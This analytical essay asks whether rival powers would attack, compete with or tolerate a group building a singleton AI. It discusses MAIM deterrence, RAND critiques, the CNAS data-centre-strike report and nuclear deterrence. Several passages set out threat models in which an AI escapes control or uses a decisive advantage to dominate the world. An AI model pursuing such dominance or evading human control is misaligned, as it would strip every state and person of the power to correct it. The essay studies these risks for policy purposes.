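# Would rival groups tolerate a single powerful group building a singleton AI, or would they act to stop it?

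## What a singleton is, and the choices open to those who watch one being built

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, strong enough that no rival can overturn it. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), set out the idea in general terms, but much of the interest in it now comes from artificial intelligence. A company or state that built a capable enough AI might put itself, or the AI, in that position, and other companies and states would then lose the power to refuse. They would probably have some warning and time to act on it, and people have argued since at least 2009 about what they would do.

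An early version of the argument appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted many of the first debates about AI risk. On 1 October 2009, PhilGoetz's post *Are you a Democrat singletonian, or a Republican singletonian?* asked whether Americans would vote to build a singleton AI if they had the choice. Readers voted the post down to minus 14, and many of the comments concern American party psychology. A commenter called wedrifid objected that other countries would never let the American public get that far, and would use nuclear weapons if they had to. Even without foreign interference, wedrifid would have bet that one of the American armed services would try to seize the system before it was finished. Another commenter, DanArmak, argued more generally that any powerful group would try to stop any other group from building a singleton of any kind, because allowing it would be a "total,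 extreme, irrevocable surrender of independence".

A third participant, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that a singleton friendly to humans in general is better than existential risk (the risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity or ruins its prospects for good), even if somebody else builds it. DanArmak granted this and answered with a scenario. A foreign government or a start-up is building a singleton and says it is for the good of all mankind. It lets nobody inspect the work, and it keeps its theories and technology to itself for fear of competition. It also turns down offers of help, since a helper might subvert its goals. The onlooker can:

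- destroy the project by force, with the biggest bombs available;
- conquer it, recover the technology and build a singleton of its own;
- conquer it, then publish everything and let anyone take part;
- ignore it;
- defend it against attackers;
- start a rival project and try to finish first, whether in secret, in public but closed to inspection, or open to all.

DanArmak predicted that most people, governments and armies would either bomb the project or seize it for themselves. Onlookers cannot check whether the AI will be friendly to humanity or only to its makers, or whether the makers are about to commit a fatal mistake. Since the winner takes all, anyone who only starts a competing project needs a reason to let the leading one continue. wedrifid allowed one exception, for onlookers who expect to finish their own AI first and can therefore ignore the other project.

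This is an armchair prediction, and nobody in the thread offered a historical case for it. The menu is also thin in the middle. Between bombing a project and ignoring it, a rival might steal its code, damage its computers, threaten it, or bargain for a share of the result, and DanArmak's list has none of these. It takes for granted an onlooker who owns bombs, too. The scenario is still a good place to start, because the prediction depends so plainly on its two premises: outsiders cannot see in, and second place is worth nothing. (DanArmak thought the first would hold for any project separate enough to have onlookers at all.)

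### What counts as a singleton

Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broader than the thread's description of an AI ruling the universe. A singleton's powers include the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A world government would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth.

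A world dictatorship would count as a singleton, and so would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart, or a human mind uploaded to a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. Bostrom's strangest example is a moral code that tells its followers to favor one another. Once enough people follow it and can catch those who cheat, everyone else gains by joining, and the whole world ends up acting in concert without conquest.

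A singleton need not be oppressive. It could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and they could choose its policies by election. A machine singleton might only guarantee security in the background, hardly noticed by the people living under it. The main argument for a singleton is that any of these forms could solve global coordination problems, for instance by ending arms races. The main argument against is that everything would depend on one system. When an ordinary state goes bad, its people can emigrate, other states can intervene, and better-run neighbours serve as a model for reform. These remedies would be unavailable under a bad singleton because there would be no states outside it.

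A rival therefore has reason to worry even about a project whose stated aims it likes. If the project turns out worse than promised, nobody will have the power to reverse it. This is as true of a world republic as of a dictatorship, which is why DanArmak's phrase "of any kind" makes sense. But that doesn't mean resistance is always wise. Bostrom warned that both forcing a singleton on a world of strong opposing powers and trying to prevent one could be costly and risky.

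### How a small lead could become a decisive one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The fear is that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a reading guide to the relevant chapter, defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In practice, that means a lead large and lasting enough to impose one's will on every rival, including nuclear powers.

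According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, since the dominant party may also have to be safe from any present or future attack. A nuclear power can wreck its enemy without being able to rule it, because the enemy can strike back. A party that has a decisive strategic advantage becomes a singleton only by using it, and Bostrom, in Grace's summary, thought an AI more likely to do so than a group of humans.

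*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lays out the steps by which believers expect a lead to grow. At present, the abilities of human researchers limit the pace of AI research. Once AI systems can do most or all of that research, the pace depends on how good the available AI is. The leading project has the best AI, so it improves faster than its rivals and its lead keeps growing. Shortages of chips or energy could slow this down, though AI might ease them by designing better chips. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, missile defences that undo mutual assured destruction, and swarms of autonomous drones. Eventually it can stop every other AI programme in the world by threat or force.

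A lead of a few months could let one project dominate the world only if AI research kept speeding itself up, as an invented example shows. Suppose two projects automate their research at a capability of 1, but the follower does so three months after the leader. If both then double their capability every four months, the leader stays about 1.7 times ahead, which is a commercial advantage but hardly world domination. Now suppose instead that the first doubling takes four months, the second two, and the third one. Seven months after automating its research, the leader has reached 8, while the follower, four months into its own run, has reached 2. The leader is now four times ahead, and the gap is still widening. Grace's summary makes the same point without the arithmetic, and adds that in past technological races the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next.

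Being ahead is also different from having won. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the last step with three lengths of time: how far the follower lags, how long the leader needs to prepare an attack, and how long the follower needs to prepare a defence. A single winner emerges if

attack time < lag + defence time.

If the attack takes 30 days to prepare, a follower who is 15 days behind and needs 20 days to prepare its defence will be ready only on day 35, which is too late. If the lag is 5 days, it will be ready on day 25 and survive. The model is about AIs acting on their own account, and it assumes that no bargain can avert the conflict, which is a large assumption when the parties are governments. But the inequality also holds for groups that direct AIs. The size of the lag therefore matters a great deal, and a small lead may not be decisive, as *Against racing to AGI*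 (2025) argues.

Some of the early steps have begun. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the companies have disclosed. By November 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had written more than 90% of the code it was merging. The share of its AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still set the broad direction and make the decisions that would be hard to reverse, such as whether to release a model. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, judged that Anthropic's internal systems were probably helping it improve its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. A single doubling of speed at one company does not show that each improvement will make the next one come sooner, as the runaway argument requires.

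Rivals will act on what they expect, and the leading companies have stated their own expectations openly, where any competitor or foreign ministry can read them. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote that once models help to build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself".

### Who the rivals are, and what each can do

DanArmak's onlooker could be anyone. In practice a rival's options depend heavily on what sort of body it is.

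A rival company can hire away the leader's researchers, outbid it for chips, copy whatever it publishes, join forces with other companies that are behind, or go to court. It cannot lawfully use force, so its most dangerous move may be to persuade a government that the leader is a threat.

A rival state can do most of this, and it can also withhold chips and materials, spy on the project, sabotage it by cyber or physical means, or bomb it. It can steal the technology too. Larks, a commenter in Grace's reading group, pointed out that a country which leaves a shared nuclear programme must build its own reactors and get hold of fissile material, whereas one which leaves a shared AI project might need only some stolen thumb drives. States can also make deals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of American leadership in AI whom Amadori and colleagues quote, wants the United States, once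 its victory is clear, to offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for a non-proliferation regime. He takes the possibility of attack seriously even though he wants America to win, since one of his reasons for the deal is to avoid "last-ditch military attempts" at sabotage.

If a private company became a singleton, its home government would be among the losers, and that government can act without a war by demanding information, ordering a halt, or taking the company over. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote a dissent for Grace's guide, thought an economically dominant firm was significantly more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. But Larks, drawing on Bostrom's chapter, argued that governments will find it easier to nationalise the most successful project than to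 ban all projects. The leader is easy to spot and small projects can hide, so a government in that position is likely to join the race.

All of this assumes that the authorities notice in time. Bostrom thought they might not, for instance if firms and academics fought the idea that their research was dangerous. Pistillo and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem in the United States, where companies report on the automation of their research voluntarily, sporadically and by their own measures. The containment protocols and emergency orders that policymakers are discussing would depend on that information. Even if a government took over the company, that would not settle matters abroad, because foreign states would then be dealing with a government instead of a company.

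### Preventive and pre-emptive force

Strategists distinguish a pre-emptive attack, which answers an assault the attacker believes is imminent, from a preventive attack, which is launched when no assault is in sight to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 is the standard example of prevention. In 2014, a commenter in Grace's reading group suggested it as a model for keeping a small group from gaining a decisive advantage through AI.

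An attack on a leading AI project would almost always be preventive, meaning that the rival would act because it fears what the project will make possible in a year or two, not because it faces an imminent attack. That makes the attack harder to justify, both legally and to allies. It also gives the rival a reason to wait, since the project may fail or the fear may prove exaggerated. The same applies to sabotage, meaning covert or open damage short of general war, though sabotage is easier to attempt and to deny.

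Fast AI progress would make the distinction harder to apply. If a project could go from promising to dominant in weeks, and then needed only days to prepare a disabling attack, a rival that waited until the threat was imminent might have no time to respond. A government that believed this would be tempted to strike early and call it self-defence.

Opinions on what rivals would do fall roughly into three groups. Some people agree with DanArmak and expect rivals to stop the leading project by sabotage or, if necessary, open attack. Others expect rivals to compete, because an attack is dangerous and uncertain, while a project in second place may still catch up. Others think rivals would tolerate a leading project if it credibly committed in advance to share power or benefits.

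## The view that rivals would stop the project

DanArmak offered little theory to support the prediction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) supplied it fifteen years later. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project, or threaten to, rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent supremacy, and that the prospect of sabotage would discourage the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the standoff in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in reply.

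Their argument is about states. MAIM matters to companies mainly because they own the data centres that a foreign government would attack.

### Why a state would not wait

Suppose a state sees a rival racing to build superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the AI, every state is in danger, including the rival. If the rival keeps control, it can dominate every other state. The first state's survival is at risk either way, so it should sabotage the project without waiting to find out whether the rival can keep control.

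A group's good intentions would not reassure anyone who doubted that it could control the AI it built. This answers Vladimir_Nesov's 2009 point that a friendly singleton built by somebody else is better than extinction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the original paper, adds that even the leading state's allies would have reason for alarm, since an AI that escaped control would threaten them too.

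Both dangers are greatest during what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AI research runs with full autonomy instead of assisting people as AI does today. A small lead would grow fastest then, and AI systems would have the most freedom to design their successors, with the least human supervision. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubted that one state could gain a decisive lead, because the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could multiply the research effort of whoever began it. They add that most of the leading companies are planning for one, and that a government cannot base its security on the hope that those companies are wrong.

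The danger from a controlled superintelligence depends on two further beliefs. The first is that its sole owner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Hendrycks and Khoja think likely. The second is that nobody could trust the owner not to use that advantage. In their example, Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. They treat this second belief as settled, but the leading group might earn some trust through visible restraint, and a rival that partly believed its promise would have less reason to attack.

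The forecast varies in strength. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), reads the original paper as predicting that countries will stop their rivals by force, with cyberattacks on data centres or even strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. The TIME essay *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* makes a weaker claim. It describes a nation close to superintelligence as an emergency for its rivals, who "might turn to threatening sabotage rather than cede power".

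A government would also have to notice the danger. Wildeford, Delaney and a third critic, David Abecassis, suspected that powerful states might lack the foresight to take aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja think little foresight is necessary, because intelligence agencies spy on rival technology and cyber commands prepare to disrupt it even when little is at stake. They assume that Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones. Their argument is a good reason to expect a government to have the means of sabotage ready. It is much harder to say whether its leader would use them against a nuclear power, and routine spying is little evidence either way.

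### From spying to strikes

Under MAIM, a worried state would first spy on the project, then covertly degrade the training of its models, and then turn to more damaging cyberattacks. If these failed, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect some leaders to consider physical attacks on data centres, because those leaders would think it worse to let one party risk dominating or destroying the world. The later steps are harder to deny and more likely to bring a military response.

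The original paper calls this sabotage preventive. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer "preemptive" because they think rivals would see the project as an imminent threat to their existence. By the usual definitions, most of the sabotage would be preventive.

The paper's boldest claim is that MAIM already describes the situation of the AI powers. The means of sabotage are fairly easy to identify, because advanced AI depends on enormous data centres, poorly guarded companies and a fragile supply of chips. But Hendrycks and Khoja infer the motive from the size of the stakes, and they cite no government that has threatened a foreign AI project to prevent a singleton. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but this was during a conflict with the United States. The attack is therefore evidence that armies now regard data centres as targets, but hardly evidence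 of how they would treat a bid for superintelligence.

There was also little visible sign in September 2025 that MAIM was deterring anyone yet. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax and that most of the leading companies are planning for a recursion, the activity that should provoke sabotage. Either these companies have not noticed the threat or they don't believe in it. MAIM might still describe what rivals would do at the last moment.

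### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

MAD prevents a nuclear attack through fear of retaliation, which strategists call deterrence by punishment. Under MAIM, a rival disables the project before it succeeds, which they call deterrence by denial.

Hendrycks and Khoja use this difference to answer several objections. Wildeford and Delaney had argued that MAIM would lack MAD's reliable retaliation, and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that neither matters, because sabotage stops a project whether or not anyone identifies the saboteur, and the risk of sabotage can deter by itself. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which aims to keep a capability from coming into existence. They add that MAIM, unlike MAD, would have to hold only for some years, until states could move to a regime based on verification.

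The differences between MAIM and nuclear deterrence also weaken the case for MAIM. A nuclear reply is close to certain and would destroy a country, whereas sabotage may fail or only delay a project. Everyone can recognise a nuclear strike, but whether an AI project has become "destabilising" is a matter of judgment. Nuclear arsenals threaten both sides in much the same way, while some states are far better than others at cyberattacks. Hendrycks and Khoja point out, correctly, that MAD has survived a good deal of strain on its own assumptions, but each side still faced annihilation if it guessed wrong. Under MAIM, a government that wrongly dismissed its rival's threat might lose some data centres and a year or two of progress.

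### Measures meant to keep the arrangement stable

Hendrycks and Khoja concede that the incentives they describe are dangerous if left alone. States that cannot see a rival's progress, and fear a sudden breakthrough, may attack too early or by mistake. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. The original paper and the reply between them propose several remedies:

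- Governments would make the steps of escalation known in advance, so that a minor act of sabotage did not look like the opening of a war.
- They would keep talking about which activities they would not accept, and tie their threats to definite national security interests.
- They would build data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer civilians.
- They would avoid fortifying their projects in ways that a rival might take for a drastic escalation.
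- They would check on one another, for instance by verifying the location of AI hardware and by using AI to help inspect data centres.

The minimal version needs no new treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja hope it would lead to one. In their view, wary states won't accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop cheating, and they won't go to the trouble of building inspection systems without a strong reason, which fear of sabotage would give them.

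Leaving its project open to sabotage would be a large concession for a state. Walls and passwords that keep out thieves also keep out foreign agencies, and an outsider cannot easily tell which the owner meant to stop. Yet if a state hardens its project and refuses transparency and negotiation despite repeated warnings, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as ample confirmation of belligerent intent. They say other states could then consider "sober next steps", which presumably means a larger attack.

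Other critics focus on accidents. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, and colleagues warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Jason Ross Arnold worries about sudden jumps in capability that catch states off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but say the race to superintelligence would create them with or without MAIM. That is a fair point, but it doesn't settle whether announcing the doctrine makes matters worse. Governments that expect sabotage have a reason to hide their projects, and hearing for years that sabotage is inevitable will make it easier for a government to order. Some early readers of *Superintelligence Strategy* complained that it presented several things as inevitable while also recommending them.

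Writers also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja apply the same words to the bid for dominance and regard sabotage as self-defence. They admit that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as the stakes become clear. They point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. For predicting what rivals will do, who is right matters less than whether an attacking government could persuade its own public and its allies that the attack was justified, which would be hard at present.

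### Whether the threat would deter anyone

A deterrent is stable when it produces a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep to theirs. Mutual restraint under MAD is an equilibrium because a state that launches first brings about its own destruction. The day after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, one critic argued that MAIM has no such equilibrium. In the critic's version of the game, a state can develop AI at a moderate pace, go all out for superintelligence, or attack the other's project. Because superintelligence might bring an infinite reward and sabotage only delays it, going all out beats moderation whatever the other side does. Once both sides see this, attacking also looks better than moderation, and restraint gives way to an arms race in which the two sides sabotage each other's projects.

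The infinite reward does most of the work in this argument. Suppose instead that the leader values winning at V and holding back at S, that sabotage would leave it with a loss of L, and that sabotage succeeds with probability q. Then racing pays if

(1 − q)V − qL > S.

Suppose, with invented values, that V = 100, S = 20 and L = 10. The leader does better by racing unless it thinks sabotage has at least a 73% chance of success. If sabotage would do it much more harm, say L = 60, a 50% chance is enough to make it stop. So the threat of sabotage can deter the leader even if the sabotage might fail and wouldn't be fatal, provided it is likely enough to succeed and would do enough harm. If V were infinite, the leader would do better by racing at any q below 1, but a government that valued anything infinitely would take any risk to get it, and governments don't generally behave like that.

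Rehman and colleagues have a better objection, which doesn't rely on infinities. They point out that halting AI development is essentially as bad for a state as suffering a MAIM attack, because it loses the programme either way. In the inequality above, S then equals −L, so racing is better than halting at any q below 1, however small the prize, and the threat of an attack cannot deter the state. Abecassis similarly argues that an attack would harm a dedicated rival too little to deter it.

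Hendrycks and Khoja give two replies. One is that MAIM would be useful even against a state bent on racing at all costs. Escalating sabotage would show that state how seriously its rivals took the matter, and force it to divert money and effort from research to defences. This may well be right, but the race would still continue, more slowly and with more attacks.

Their other reply is more promising. Rivals could reserve their severest threats for especially risky activities, above all a recursion, and leave the rest of the AI industry alone. A state that gave up recursion would then keep its data centres, its companies and the income from them, all of which it could lose if it went ahead. Holding back would be worth much more than being sabotaged, so Rehman's equality would no longer hold. This works only if rivals can tell a forbidden project from a permitted one, and the leader believes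 they would leave permitted projects alone.

### Where the line would be

Some critics say MAIM cannot work because it has no redlines, meaning thresholds that would reliably provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that one redline is a recursion, in which a huge fleet of AIs engineers the next generation of AI without human help. They think disrupting a rival state's recursion would clearly be warranted.

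Abecassis objects that a recursion might finish in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months to years according to most projections. If those projections were wrong, states could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier line with a wider margin. But an earlier line would forbid more of the ordinary research that states want to keep, which would bring back the problem Rehman raised.

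Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a redline doesn't have to be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws that depend on vague words like "reasonable" still constrain people. The power grid is a weak example, because a state might leave it alone for many other reasons. But the general point is sound, since a leader who doesn't know exactly where the line is may keep well away from it.

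Vagueness is safer when the forbidden act is sudden and obvious, like destroying a power grid. Automating AI research is neither sudden nor obvious. During 2026, Claude came to lead a growing share of Anthropic's research without any single event that a foreign ministry could have identified as crossing a line. Hendrycks and Khoja partly recognise this difficulty, since they agree that threatening sabotage over something as empty as "AGI" would not shape a rival's expectations.

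### What CNAS advised Washington to do

The best-known recent proposal to prepare for intervention, *Superpowers and AGI* (27 August 2026), nonetheless uses AGI as its threshold. Jacob Stokes, who served on the Obama administration's national security staff, wrote it for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with close ties to government. Stokes asks how the United States and China would behave if AGI were imminent or already existed. He makes no judgment about whether it will arrive.

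Two of his nine recommendations are that Washington hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. The others are less confrontational and include diplomatic channels with China that have AGI on the agenda, better ways of tracking the inputs to AGI, and programmes to cushion its effects on society.

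Press coverage simplified the proposal. On 4 September, Wilkins (2026) kept the word "consider" in the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes on Chinese Data Centers*. A week later, the German technology site WinFuture published *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), whose headline called it a crazy proposal for the United States to bomb China's AGI data centres. TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI, says Former Obama Admin Official*, phrased the idea as an instruction.

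The headlines had some basis. In the passages that TechRadar quotes, Stokes discusses sabotage by infiltration or cyberattack, which he thinks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He then describes missiles and bombs as the "final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. At an online event in early September, he also said that American agencies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. So he does want the government to think about strikes before a crisis, but he lists them as an option without recommending them. He recommends an exercise on when and how to intervene, which might end with the conclusion that the United States shouldn't.

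Stokes's reasoning also differs from MAIM's. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state with sole access to superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals completely. Stokes, writing about the lower threshold of AGI, holds that building it "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The owner would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence at a reasonable cost, and might fail. If he is right, a rival that comes second has time to recover, and theft becomes a sensible alternative to attack. A government that prepares to steal the technology after China has built it evidently sees some value in coming second, unlike DanArmak's onlooker, who had to stop the leader because second place was worth nothing.

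Stokes also allows that AGI's arrival may be neither discrete nor observable. An exercise on when to intervene might therefore fail at the start, because the players would first have to decide whether China was close to AGI. Beijing also may not view AGI the way Hendrycks and Khoja assume it does. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for China but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

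The Chinese response focused on the strikes. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, described talk of using force against civilian infrastructure as indistinguishable from terrorism. It stressed that CNAS has long advised the American government and that Stokes once worked in the White House, and it suggested that such ideas could become official policy. A single think-tank report and an angry editorial are poor evidence of what the American and Chinese governments would do. The exchange does show that a proposal to study intervention can easily be taken as a threat to intervene, even before a government has adopted it. Under MAIM that would be partly intended, since a threat can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. The editorial, however, called for open international cooperation on AI and promised that China "will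 not let this fantasy succeed", without suggesting that China should slow its AI research.

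## The view that rivals would compete rather than attack

A government could share every fear behind MAIM and still decide against an attack. It could instead speed up its own AI programme, copy or steal the leader's work, withhold chips and materials, and prepare its armed forces and infrastructure for a world in which a rival has the better AI. People who expect this response think governments would worry about a rival's singleton, but that attacking a nuclear power would be so dangerous, and so unlikely to end the threat, that most would rather keep competing.

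Both camps expect rivals to use spying and minor cyberattacks, which are the lowest steps of MAIM's escalation and also ordinary tools of competition. They disagree about what a rival would do if those tools failed to close the gap with the leading group.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that RAND later published in revised form, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether the race for AGI would make war between states more likely. They treat this as a political question and suppose that rapid progress towards AGI continues.

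### When fear of decline leads to an attack

A state that expects to grow weaker may prefer to fight now. Burdette and Demelash think this is most likely when the state expects a large shift in power that would leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and also believes that force could prevent the shift at a reasonable cost. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, sets out their four variables. As Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes them, they are:

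- **The expected shift in power.** A state has more reason to attack if it expects the shift to be large, fast and lasting. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up.
- **How well an attack would work.** Ending a project is worth more than delaying it by a few months.
- **What an attack would cost.** This includes the enemy's retaliation.
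- **How inevitable conflict with the rival seems.** Conflict here includes extortion, meaning excessive demands that a stronger rival could make without fighting.

The second and third variables tend to conflict. Planting malicious code in a training cluster is inexpensive and deniable, but the project may recover within weeks. Missiles could do more lasting damage, but firing them at the United States or China would be an act of war against a country with nuclear weapons. An attacker may have no effective way to stop a nuclear power's project without risking unacceptable retaliation. A project in a small country without nuclear weapons or strong allies would have much less protection.

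The fourth variable explains why a lead doesn't alarm everyone equally. Britain might fall far behind the United States in AI without considering bombing American data centres, because it doesn't expect the United States to invade or extort it. But this reasoning covers only the danger that the leader will use its new power against others. Hendrycks and Khoja also fear that the leader will lose control of its AI, and that danger would give even a friendly state some reason to intervene.

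Burdette and Demelash then worked through three scenarios in which the pressure to act might lead to war. They concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state was more likely to start a war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop somebody else from getting one.

The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both of the working paper's conclusions but replaces "preventive war" with "preventive attacks" in the second. A raid on a single data centre is an attack even if no war follows, so the finding that war is unlikely does not rule out a limited strike.

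In the passage that Clark quotes, the final version also says that an attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. People who expect a singleton hold similar beliefs, so the low estimate is most reassuring to someone who doubts that governments will come to share those beliefs.

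### Why the owner of a monopoly might strike first

The four variables suggest some reasons why the winner of the race would be more likely to attack than its rivals. Suppose the United States has AGI and China is a year behind. American leaders can now judge how valuable AGI is from what it has done for their economy and weapons. They also have a rough idea of when they will lose their monopoly. Their AGI may have given them cyberweapons that China cannot yet match, and better defences against retaliation.

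China was in a much worse position to attack a year or two earlier. It would have had to use ordinary weapons against a project that might have failed anyway, to prevent a danger nobody had yet seen.

The American leaders might still choose not to attack. If they expected their lead to keep growing by itself, as believers in runaway AI research do, they could wait. They would be most tempted to attack if their monopoly were valuable but temporary. They could also offer China a share of the benefits, and they would have to consider that China would still have nuclear weapons.

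The finding complicates the case for competing. A rival that lets the leading project finish and then tries to catch up may become a target just as it is about to succeed. Stokes suggests that Washington prepare to steal AGI if China builds it first, but a Chinese government with a monopoly would want to prevent such an operation. Burdette and Demelash may well be right that this later danger is greater, but a rival that foresees it has more reason to think conflict inevitable, which by their own reasoning makes an early attack more attractive.

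### Whether nuclear weapons would protect the loser

A state can accept losing the AI race if it could still defend itself afterwards. The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would ensure this. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

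Fearon starts from the fact that nuclear powers can destroy one another's cities. A state that keeps this ability is dangerous to invade, even for an enemy with AGI and swarms of drones, and it can resist extortion over its most vital interests. To remove the ability, the enemy would have to find and disable nearly all of the defender's nuclear weapons at once. That operation would require an enormous number of things to go right, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. The defender could also disconnect its command systems from outside networks, deploy decoys, or choose between plans by tossing a coin, whose result no intelligence could predict without information it could not get.

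Missile defence wouldn't solve the attacker's problem either. Fearon doubts that a perfect shield is possible, and points out that nuclear weapons don't have to arrive by missile. A desperate government might smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory and hide them there, just as smugglers bring huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to keep them out.

Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first is unlikely to bring the kind of military advantage that would justify an all-out arms race or a pre-emptive attack. If he is right, rivals have no need to attack, but they also have no need to race desperately, so his argument supports only half of the view that they would compete rather than attack. It also implies that no state could become a singleton by force while its enemies could still destroy its cities.

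Fearon admits that some imaginable powers would defeat his argument. He has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, though he adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the top five problems then. If we allow AGI any power consistent with the laws of physics, he says, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to get it first would make little sense, he argues, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. This is a useful check on arguments that assume unlimited powers, but it doesn't show that real AGI will lack the powers an attacker would need.

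Nuclear deterrence also doesn't protect companies or states without nuclear weapons, and a nuclear state might keep its territory while losing its markets and most of its influence. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore the ability to retaliate could be risky as well as expensive. For example, a government that thought its cities contained an enemy's hidden nuclear devices would hardly feel more secure.

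In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that the Cold War offers little comfort. He points out that nuclear stability came only after years of developing doctrines, diplomacy and confidence-building measures, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information.

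Brundage also gives a reason for rivals to keep competing. AI companies are so poorly defended that other states could probably nearly catch up by stealing from them. Their main handicap would then be a shortage of computing power. But he thinks fierce competition makes disaster more likely even if no rival attacks, because companies and governments cut corners on safety when they fear falling behind.

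Sarah Kreps, another contributor, thinks the main danger lies in the long, uncertain period before AGI, because states misjudge each other most when they cannot tell what the others have or intend, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the crises of 1945 to 1962. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer than a slow and secretive one. She assumes that governments and companies could observe some signs of each other's progress, such as published test results and computing use. Her argument depends heavily on this assumption, which may not hold in the race she recommends, since competitors have strong reasons to hide what they are doing. A fast, secret race would carry both the risk of misjudgment that worries her and the danger that Brundage describes.

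### RAND's case against MAIM

Members of the same RAND circle had objected to MAIM almost as soon as it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 13 March 2025). They argued that a state loses as much by halting its programme as by suffering an attack, and they doubted that governments could carry out the threat or control its effects. Mazarr later restated these doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

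Neither the United States nor China, he says, could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Each would also know too little about the other's progress to justify starting a war, especially since there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could prevent it, so the threat might even encourage that state to hurry. Meanwhile, each side would watch the other with near paranoia. The three colleagues had warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

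Hendrycks and Khoja's answers on redlines and accidents don't rebut the objection about targets, but that objection has limits. An attacker trying to destroy the whole American AI industry would have hundreds of targets, but one trying to interrupt a particular training run would have far fewer and might prefer a cyberattack, as MAIM's proponents expect.

The claim that neither side could carry out the threat is also in some tension with the claim that both would be ready to strike. Both can be true if frightened leaders overestimate what a strike would achieve. In that case, the difficulty of attacking is a better reason to reject MAIM as a policy than to doubt that someone will try to attack.

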